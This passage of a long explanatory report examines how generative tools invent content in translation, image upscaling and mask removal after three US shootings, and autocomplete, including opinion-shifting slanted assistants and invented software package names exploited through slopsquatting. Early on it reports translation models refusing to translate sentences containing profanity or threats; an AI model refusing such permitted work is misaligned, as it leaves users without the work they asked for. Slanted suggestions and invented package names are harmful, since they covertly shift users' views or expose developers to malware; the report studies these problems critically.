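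The same confusion also arises by accident. In the material Vasileva and Sim examined, models refused to translate sentences because they contained obscenities, threats or copyrighted text. One user had sworn about a file that would not open, and instead of translating the sentence, the model wrote that it was not comfortable with the profanity and offered to help with a politer version. Another model, asked to translate the fraction "1/3" into Japanese, added a comment that no translation was needed. Both outputs would be reasonable in a conversation with the person who wrote the text, but they are failures as translations, though easy to spot.

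Developers cannot train translation models to ignore all instructions, because customers want to give some. WMT (2026), a yearly conference that compares translation systems, announced that it would supply extra instructions with each text and count it as an error if a system didn't follow them. WMT considered instructions on matters such as formal address, glossaries and slang. A system therefore has to follow a request that accompanies the text, but translate the same request if it appears inside the text.

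Google has since added alternative translations and two buttons to Translate, which *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced on 26 February 2026. The "understand" button explains the differences between the translations, and the "ask" button lets the user ask follow-up questions. The features began in the app in the United States and India. The announcement does not mention the February fault, and a separate button for questions does not by itself stop a model from answering a question that appears in the text. In June 2026 Google also added a Gemini model for live speech to the Translate app, according to Vesti.az's *Google встроила Gemini в свой переводчик*.

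### The benchmark behind "33% to 60%"

The most alarming figures on translation come from a study of 17 models and 11 language pairs by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and Tianjin University. Citing this study, Voss wrote in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (November 2026) that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. Read that way, the figures would mean that at least a third of translations are unfaithful, which regular users of these tools would have noticed.

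The paper itself, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, explains where the numbers come from. The researchers built their benchmark, HalloMTBench, as follows:

1. They drew 4.07 million sentence pairs at random from two large collections, with English as the source and 11 widely used languages as targets.
2. They had four commercial models translate all the English sentences, which produced about 16 million translations.
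3. Three other models judged each translation, and the researchers kept those that at least two judges flagged.
4. Professional linguists checked the flagged translations and confirmed 5,435 failures.

The 17 models then translated only the source sentences behind those 5,435 failures. Sixteen of them failed on between 33% and 58% of these sentences, and a small model from ByteDance, Seed-X-PPO-7B, failed on 84%. The percentages therefore measure only how often a model fails on sentences that one of four models had already failed on.

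A model's failure rate on sentences chosen because it mistranslated them is a poor guide to how often it fails in everyday use. Suppose a model that always gives the same output for the same input mistranslates 33 of 100,000 sentences. If it is tested again on only those 33, its failure rate is 100%, although its real rate is 0.033%. The comparison of Whisper with its competitors had the same weakness.

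The 16.28 million translations behind the benchmark give a better idea of the everyday rate. They included 5,435 confirmed failures, which is 0.033%, or about one in 3,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the judges will have missed some failures. Wu and colleagues also plot the rate on the unselected sentences by length. It peaks at about 0.24%, or one in 400, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, which give a model little context. It is lowest between 100 and 499 characters, then rises again for longer texts.

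The researchers also count untranslated text, endless repetition and output in the wrong language as failures, so many of the failures are not invented content. Wrong-language output, which most readers would notice at once, made up 69% of the failures collected from GPT-4o-mini and 67% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max, however, 69% of the failures were additions. In one example from the paper, a person "got" a television box for upstairs. The Chinese translation says that the person bought it on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, and nothing in the sentence would make a Chinese reader suspicious.

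The benchmark is still useful for its intended purpose of finding out which kinds of sentences cause trouble and how models differ. The leading models score close to 0% on older collections of translation failures, because researchers gathered those mostly from earlier neural systems, with weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The new benchmark's ranking calls for some caution, however, because the 17 models tested include the four that supplied the failures, and the test is likely to be harder for those four than for the rest.

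The judging adds further uncertainty. The panel of models agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of additions, but that figure covers only confirmed failures, so it does not show how often the panel flags a faithful translation.

At one failure in 3,000, a platform that automatically translates ten million posts a day would produce more than 3,000 faulty translations daily. The estimate covers only well-resourced languages and translation out of English, so it cannot be applied to Kannada. Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation* reports that researchers from Apple and Boston University also linked inventions by language models to quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals in the source text.

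### Better translations on average

Newer systems do translate better overall. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, including language models and popular online translators. Professional annotators marked the errors in the output for about half of the 30 language pairs. Dranch (2025), a co-author of the findings, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that language models beat conventional engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex on every task, and that Gemini 2.5 had the most wins. The organisers chose difficult texts, so the result does not depend on easy sentences that every system gets right.

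A 2026 report from the company Intento had similar findings. According to Voss, language models made a median of 31 errors per 1,000 words, weighted by severity, while conventional engines made 58. That is a substantial gain for someone who needs to understand a letter or a web page, and the older engines also invented content.

Neither comparison counts inventions separately, and a system with fewer errors overall can still invent more than an older one, as Whisper did on Supreme Court recordings. A newer dataset, from *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), could make a direct comparison easier. Professional translators marked the exact location of hallucinations in its 350,959 samples, which cover 38 language pairs. The dataset is mainly for training and testing detectors, and it could provide the rate of hallucination in everyday use only if its samples represent what people actually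 translate.

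## AI-upscaled images after three shootings

After three shootings in the United States between September 2025 and January 2026, people ran photographs and video frames through AI tools, hoping to see more detail. Others then drew conclusions about the people in the pictures from details the tools had added.

### Many sharp originals for one blurred image

Suppose a program shrinks an image by replacing each block of four pixels with one pixel of their average brightness. A block with the values 0, 10, 0 and 10 becomes a single 5, as does a block with 10, 0, 10 and 0 or a block of four 5s. Nobody can tell from the small image alone whether the original had a stripe, the opposite stripe or an even grey. Tests of upscalers often require 16 output pixels for each source pixel, which is much harder.

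The upscaler still has to write a value for every pixel. Suppose one lost pixel was either 0 or 10, with equal chance. The squared error is the square of the difference between the value the software writes and the true one:

| What the software writes | Possible squared errors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 or 10 at random | 0 or 100 | 50 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 at random | 6.25 or 56.25 | 31.25 |

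Always writing 5 gives the lowest average error, but the original pixel was never 5, and an image full of such averages looks blurred. Choosing randomly between 0 and 10 gives realistic contrast and the correct value half the time. The other pixels are off by the full 10, and a viewer cannot tell which ones they are.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this conflict is general. One measure of realism in the paper is how often an ideal observer could tell the software's outputs from real images. In the example, that observer would recognise every 5 as artificial but could do no better than chance with the random values. For any measure of error, software that reaches a certain limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. The pixel example reaches that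 maximum, with an error of 50 compared with the lowest possible 25.

The last steps towards realism cost the most. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve for squared error, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

error = lowest possible error + (reduction in the realism gap)²

The realism gap here is the distance between the values the software writes and those in real images. If the software always writes 5, the gap is 5. Writing 2.5 or 7.5 instead halves the gap and adds 2.5², or 6.25, to the error. Closing the rest of the gap adds another 18.75. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) proves a related result about reliability, that perfect realism entails at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

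Twice the error is usually tolerable in a holiday photograph, where nobody minds if the leaves on a distant tree are wrong. But the average error in an image, as in a transcript, may not reflect a serious mistake, because the few dozen pixels that form a small face's mouth and chin hardly affect the average.

### How much upscalers invent

Generative upscaling is now an ordinary feature, for instance in the zoom of Google's Pixel 10 Pro phones. For *VHA*, researchers at Seoul National University shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height and enlarged them again with six generative upscalers. They then asked 200 people to rate the 540 results for lost, changed or added content, ignoring mere blur. The usual measures of image quality correlated only weakly with these ratings. The best reached 0.30, where 1 would be perfect, so a developer who uses them to choose an upscaler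 learns little about how much content it invents.

The researchers' own score, which uses a vision-language model to compare the enlarged image with the original, had a correlation of 0.65. Plain enlargement, which only blends neighbouring pixels, scored better than all six upscalers on two collections of test photographs, even though it produces blurry images and the score also penalises lost detail. On one collection it scored 0.99, while the upscalers scored between 1.02 and 1.44 (lower is better).

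But an upscaler can sometimes invent less without losing sharpness. When the researchers retrained the best of the six with a penalty for invention, its score fell to 0.95 and its images stayed sharp. The penalty came from a program trained to predict the same score, so some of the fall was to be expected. But the retrained upscaler also reproduced the original pixels more accurately, so the earlier version had not reached the limit that Blau and Michaeli describe, and today's upscalers can still improve in both sharpness and accuracy.

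In the three shootings, the tools reporters could name were general-purpose chatbots, which can redraw an entire scene. In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) tested one such image editor, from Google, on 35 damaged or blurred images with 12 differently worded requests. When the request did not mention preserving the content, an average of two images in 35 had a severe change, such as an added object or a distorted shape. When the request did mention it, the average fell to one in 70. The editor had the most trouble with small faces, crowds and badly degraded images, and footage of a shooting often has all three.

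Twenty people then rated the visual quality of restorations by five models and liked the Google editor's best. They rarely marked an image down for shifted colours or an altered background. Because Sun and colleagues had asked about quality, this shows only that a pleasing picture gives people little reason to look for such changes, not that they are unable to notice them.

### The suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk

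A gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist, at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. The next day the FBI began publishing security-camera pictures of a "person of interest". According to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), only one of the six pictures it released showed the man's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance the pictures. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok produced images of a different person. The flag and what looked like an eagle on the man's shirt became a white patch of random shapes, and his sunglasses changed shape. DW also found that Grok had added a watch to a bare wrist, a meaningless symbol to the cap and an extra person to the background. When one user asked for better quality, Grok turned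 the man into a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures, which had a Grok watermark, on Facebook and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". More than 1,000 people shared the post, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but refused to remove it because, it said, government agencies should not delete posts. In the note, the office warned that AI may distort glasses and shirt designs and make skin look waxy. The part of the note that FOX 13 News quotes does not mention the more serious possibility that AI had invented the face.

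Jim Bueermann, a former police chief whom the station interviewed, rejected the comparison of such pictures to police sketches. He feared that the FBI would waste time on false leads, and that people might not report a suspect who did not resemble the widely shared fake. Unlike a sketch, which draws on a witness's memory and looks like a drawing, the Grok pictures contained no new evidence and looked like better photographs.

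On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of the man they had arrested, Tyler Robinson. A TikTok video set it beside an altered picture and concluded from differences in the nose, lips and chin that "there are two different people here". The faces did differ, but Grok had generated one of them. Other posts used the same comparison to suggest that the FBI had caught the wrong man. PolitiFact and DW corrected the claim by identifying the altered picture, and DW made a similar one with ChatGPT to show how easily such pictures arise.

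### The agent who shot Renee Good

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, and no recording showed him without it, according to Duke's *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (2026). X users gave Grok screenshots from the videos and asked it to remove the mask. Grok produced complete but invented faces, and one post showing such a face drew over a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026).

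The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the face. By the next morning, strangers were attacking at least two uninvolved men, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, found his Facebook page full of abuse. He said that he did not live in Minnesota or work for ICE, and that he had 20 inches of hair. The other Steve Grove was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring what it believed to be a coordinated disinformation campaign. The newspaper and other outlets soon identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

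The link between the invented face and the false name is less certain than some accounts suggest. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) states that someone ran the face through a reverse image search, which led to the publisher. But the NPR report it cites describes the origin of the name as unclear. Gizmodo says only that people appeared to be running the pictures through facial recognition. The invented face spread with the false name and made it look better supported, but it may not have been the source of the name.

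The case is also an imperfect example of a conversion tool inventing content, because users who asked Grok to remove a mask were asking for something the photograph lacks. Grok did what they asked. The error was treating the result as the hidden face, and the users' own word, "unmask", encourages that belief.

Cooper and Farid measured how closely such faces match the real ones. They removed the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them. They repeated the test with Grok on 80 portraits. A facial recognition program scored each result's similarity to the original from −1 to 1. Two real photographs of the same person average 0.71, and photographs of two different people average 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

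The researchers also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. Whether two faces count as a match depends on how many false matches the user will accept:

| Chance that a stranger matches | Unmasked senators who fail to match their own portrait | False matches in a search of one million strangers |
|---|---|---|
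| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | About 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | About 1 |

The last column follows from the first and shows why the faces are useless for finding an unknown person. With a loose setting, the search returns thousands of names, and the right one may not be among them. With a strict setting, it misses the right person about half the time and may still return a stranger. Even at the strictest setting, fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person failed to match.

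The completed faces resembled their originals far more than a stranger's face would, so Gizmodo overstates the problem when it calls an unmasked picture roughly as useful as a random photograph from the internet. But much of that resemblance may come from the eyes and forehead, which were visible in the masked photographs. The study did not run the masked photographs through the same program, so it cannot show whether the invented half helped or harmed the match. The senators are also famous enough for their faces to be in the models' training data, and the chatbots might complete an ordinary person's face less accurately.

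The chatbots' results also varied between attempts. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. A user who generates only one image does not see this variation.

### The frame from the Alex Pretti video

Federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. The main dispute was whether he had threatened them with a gun. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a 9-millimetre handgun. Videos show him holding a phone before agents tackled him. An agent then took a gun from Pretti's belt before the shooting began, the videos show.

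Within a day or so, a sharp picture of the struggle was circulating. It came from a real but blurry frame of an eyewitness video, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). In the sharp version, a kneeling agent has no head or hands, a leg merges with a gun on the ground, and a man's boot looks like a jagged rock. The most consequential change, reported by Briceño (2026) in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, is that Pretti seems to hold a handgun. A frame-by-frame review in Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image Of ICE Encounter With Alex Pretti* (2026) established that an agent had already disarmed him by the moment shown in the frame.

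Briceño found Google's invisible watermark in the picture, so one of the company's AI tools had created or edited it. Nobody has published the request that produced it. The close match with the video suggests that someone asked for an enhancement. If so, this is the best of the three examples of a conversion that went wrong. The gun probably has the same kind of explanation as the misread digit on the invoice, since the model may well have added a weapon because weapons are common in scenes full of armed officers.

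People on opposite sides used the picture. Retired general Raymond Thomas posted it without a caption in reply to statements by two Trump administration officials. Former Sky News presenter Kay Burley called it a "deeply troubling image". She later replied to a reader who said it was AI-generated, distinguishing between a photo and an image. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor in a speech condemning the killing, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

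Anyone who looked closely should have seen from the headless agent that the picture had been altered. Briceño's article had already appeared on 27 January, two days before Durbin posted a video of the speech. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *AI-Manipulated Alex Pretti Image Reaches Senate as MS NOW Edits Coverage*, Durbin's office later said that staff had not realised the picture was edited, and expressed regret. The television channel MS NOW had also used the picture, and replaced its thumbnail on YouTube with an editor's note.

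After the government published a photograph of Pretti's gun, some users enhanced blurry video to check whether it showed the same weapon. In CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, says the tools produced a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the real one. As with Robinson's mugshot, the comparison could only test the tool's guess at what the footage showed.

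### What enhancement can recover

Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that the Pretti picture was an AI-enhanced video frame. He told NPR, about the invented faces of the ICE agent, that an enhanced image may be clear and yet "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". Farid and Cooper argue in their study that better models will not necessarily solve the problem. When a chin is hidden, a model has to infer it from other people's chins, so a face unmasked by AI is "at best a good guess".

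That argument is decisive where the source contains no information, as under a mask, but weaker where a face is merely blurred or turned away, since some information about the person remains. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), which Farid co-wrote, found that AI correction and restoration can help a recognition program, but only under certain conditions. It warns against applying them blindly to every image and adds that a picture people find better may not be better evidence. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment, describing a method tested on photographs of 3,000 people from a public collection as improving image quality while preserving identity.

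*Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) combines features from several images of the same person, because one low-resolution face may contain too little information. The added detail is then based partly on evidence about that person instead of being entirely guessed. The method works only if the images all show the same person, which is often what an investigator is trying to find out.

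According to *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, enhancement may bring the right person into a list of candidates, but it may also bring in strangers or push the right person out. In one example, a search with the original security-camera image found the man's police photograph, though with a low score, while a search with the sharpened image did not find it.

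The guidance therefore permits such tools only with extreme caution, and requires investigators to check any possible match against the original image. It leaves open how courts should treat enhanced video. The requirement would have settled the argument over Robinson's chin, because anyone who doubted the arrest would have had to compare the mugshot with the FBI's own photograph, in which a cap and sunglasses hide much of the face.

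## Autocomplete that supplies the content

Autocompleted text has no original to compare it with, unlike an enhanced photograph. Its source is what the writer means to say, and no full record of that exists, since the words already typed are only a clue to it.

### From the next word to whole passages

Early autocomplete finished a word from its first letters, and later systems offered the next one to three words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports that designers avoided longer suggestions because reading one could take longer than typing the same words. Older code editors listed the variables and functions already in the program, so even a useless suggestion named something that existed.

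Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe Google's move to longer suggestions in email. An earlier feature, Smart Reply, chose short answers from a list that people had compiled. Smart Compose instead writes a continuation word by word, based on the text so far, the subject line, the previous message and the date. It shows the continuation only if its confidence score is high enough. For a suggestion of n words, the score is in essence an average:

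score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability of one word, given everything before it. Averaging keeps length alone from lowering a suggestion's score, but the score then no longer shows how likely the whole phrase is. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a one-word suggestion and a five-word suggestion get the same score, although the five-word phrase has a probability of only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Google set the threshold according to how often it wanted suggestions to appear.

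Chen and colleagues tested several models on emails that people had already written, and counted how often a suggestion exactly matched the writer's next words. For the largest model, 85% of one-word suggestions matched, as did 53% of two-word suggestions and 44% of five-word suggestions. A mismatch is not always a fault, since there are many ways to say the same thing. The test works only if the writer has not seen the suggestion, because a writer who sees it may adopt it, and the match would then not show that the software had predicted the writer's words.

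Newer assistants suggest much more text. The one that Jakesch and colleagues tested suggested at least two sentences, and coding assistants write whole functions, along with commands that install other people's software.

### Writers who have not yet decided

Only the writer can judge whether a suggestion is faithful, but they may not have decided what to say when it appears. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short post with an AI assistant, replaying the writing session to help them remember it, and also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed the suggested idea. They tended to ask whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is an easier test than whether they would have said it.

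Topics that came up in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. Part of this link may run the other way, because the model also continues topics that the writer has started. The writers felt in full control because they could edit everything.

A writer who reads an autocomplete suggestion may come to agree with it, and will then judge it faithful. Transcription doesn't have this problem, because a bad transcript leaves the recording unchanged. To find out whether suggestions change writers' views, researchers have to compare people who saw suggestions with people who did not.

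### Experiments with slanted assistants

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

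People who wrote without an assistant called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The paper reports that the favourable assistant made favourable sentences 2.04 times more likely, and that the critical one made critical sentences 2.0 times more likely. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives odds ratios. If they are odds ratios, the favourable share rose from 28% to about 44% rather than doubling.

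The participants then answered a survey about their own views. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely individual answers vary, opinions shifted by 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The writing shifted more, by 0.5. Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the slant must have mattered, not just the presence of an assistant.

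Haste explains some of the effect on the writing. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts shifted by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete.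 The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group that wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new information cannot account for the whole shift.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to accept nothing, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is not a randomized comparison. But the likely bias makes the result more convincing, because these people probably started out further than average from the assistant's position. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

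The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Some participants were told the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion, and Mor Naaman, a co-author, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that nothing helped. Because the participants were divided among several groups, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the warnings clearly did not eliminate the shift.

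Most participants again missed the slant. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One suggestion completed "In my view" with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, so the software supplied both the opinion and a legal argument for it.

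Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so they do not show whether the shifts last. They also used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. A company could slant its assistant too, but these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in an ordinary email program.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

An assistant can push writers in one direction without being told to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o with writers in India and the United States. They instructed it only to give short, sensible completions. The 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Of the 118 writers, 65 received suggestions from the same assistant and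 the rest wrote without it.

For food, the assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first, and for the festival it always suggested Christmas. None of the Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays by Indians who had them. The share of essays about Christmas hardly changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. These numbers are too small to show that the assistant changed what people chose.

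The evidence of a change in style is stronger. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the essays were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The two groups' essays became more similar by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had the assistant and by 0.12 when only the Americans had it, so the Indians' writing shifted more toward the Americans' than the reverse. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they assume that almost 7,000 pairs of essays are independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

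In a separate test that supports the conclusion, the researchers trained a simple program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email asking for leave. Such emails don't require any mention of national dishes or holidays. The program was right 83% of the time for emails written without autocomplete suggestions and 60% of the time for those written with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been correct about 55% of the time.

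One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who was shown suggestions, also mentioned lamps but accepted phrases about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Nothing in the second essay is false, and its author may have been content with it. But when many writers accept such phrases, their essays contain fewer details that only they could have supplied.

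The assistant also clearly saved time. Indian participants finished 35% faster with it and Americans 30% faster. The Indians accepted more suggestions but saved a similar amount of time, and they changed accepted text in slightly more of their essays.

### Software packages that do not exist

In code, some invented content is easier to identify because a public record shows whether the thing exists. Programmers usually rely on packages, or bundles of reusable code, which they get from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They can download and install a package with a single command containing its name. Anyone can upload a new package to either registry without review.

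Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 language models produce 576,000 code samples in the two languages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The researchers obtained most of the names by asking each model which packages its code or the task would require, much as a user might after an error message, so these rates do not measure bad install commands, which were rare.

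An invented package name does little damage at first, because the installation fails. But an attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent and upload malicious software under one of them. The next developer to receive that name can then install the package without any error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack depends on the model inventing the same name again, and many names do recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did.

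*Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter article by the same researchers, gives several reasons why developers install such packages unchecked: pressure to deliver quickly, the models' confident tone, and "vibe coding", in which people build programs from a model's suggestions without closely reviewing them. A careful developer may look the name up and find it, because the attacker has registered it and perhaps written convincing documentation. Spracklen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software.

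A model may itself add details that reassure the reader that a false name is real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an npm package that does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 treated it as real, and one response included an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Asked about another nonexistent package, a model attributed it to Microsoft, which gives the reader a reason not to check. In both cases the user supplied the false name, and the models erred by building on it.

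### Invented packages in 2026

The best recent measurement comes from Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, who ran five newer models on the prompts from the 2024 study in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
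| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level. The commercial models seem to have improved little since 2024, when the best of them had a rate of 3.59%. But that comparison is loose, because Churilov took the names from install commands and lines of code that load packages rather than asking the models for lists. The models also had no access to the registries, and an assistant that can look up a name before suggesting it might do much better.

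Small models that people run on their own computers still invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a package hallucination rate of 63.1% for one small Qwen model in the language Rust. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checking program flagged 21.7% of the packages that locally run models named, but half of the flagged packages existed, so about 11% were invented.

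In Churilov's test, all five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers do not seem to be doing this on a large scale. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Churilov did not inspect most of these packages, and some may belong to researchers or defenders, but at least one contained malware. Churilov's list of the shared names was accidentally public for those six months and had no detectable effect, although the test could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

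### Whether accepting a suggestion is a check

Defenders of autocomplete can argue, with some justification, that it hides nothing, because the suggestion appears on the screen and enters the text only if the writer accepts it. An invented sentence in a transcript is unmarked among hundreds of real ones, whereas people reject most of what autocomplete offers. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues accepted 12% of the suggestions, and those in the study by Jakesch and colleagues wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. A glance is enough to check a routine greeting or the end of a common phrase.

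A real package name and an invented one can look equally plausible, so developers have to check where the package came from, who maintains it and how long it has existed. The suggestion includes none of this information. Asking a model whether a package is valid can catch some invented names. When Spracklen and colleagues tested four models this way, three of them were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output. But a model that relies on the registry to answer will label an invented name as valid if an attacker has already registered it.

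For opinions, the reply depends on rejected suggestions having no effect, and the people who shifted without accepting any are evidence against that. It also depends on writers knowing their own views well enough to notice when the text departs from them. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Notes made beforehand give a writer something to compare the finished text with that the software hasn't influenced.

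## What users expect of these tools and which errors they catch

People may rely too heavily on a conversion tool because they do not know it contains a generative model. They may also know this but misjudge where the tool is likely to fail, or expect errors but still overlook one when it occurs. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence on them is uneven.

### Knowing that a generative model is inside

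Experiments with these tools usually reveal little about users' awareness, because researchers tell participants that a machine produced the text. Surveys of people who chose an AI tool themselves are more informative. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital early that year. Of the 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, 73% were concerned about factual errors or hallucinations, as were 77% of the other 70. Most regular users therefore did not assume that the software would reproduce information faithfully.

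Nearly all the regular users worked with ChatGPT, and everyone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is AI. Someone who scans a page, zooms in with a phone camera or reads an automatically translated post hasn't deliberately opened an AI tool, and the hospital survey cannot show what that person believes. People who know that a product uses AI can still misunderstand what it does. Stephen Morgan, the Scottish social work director who compared an AI note-taker to a Dictaphone and a typist, knew that the council had bought an AI product.

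### Predicting where a translation will fail

A user's mental model of a tool is their working belief about what it does and where it is likely to fail. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) measured these beliefs with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. They recruited 45 people online, most proficient in English, whose French ranged from basic to fluent. In each of 16 rounds, a participant could listen to a French passage and read Whisper's English translation, along with a multiple-choice question.

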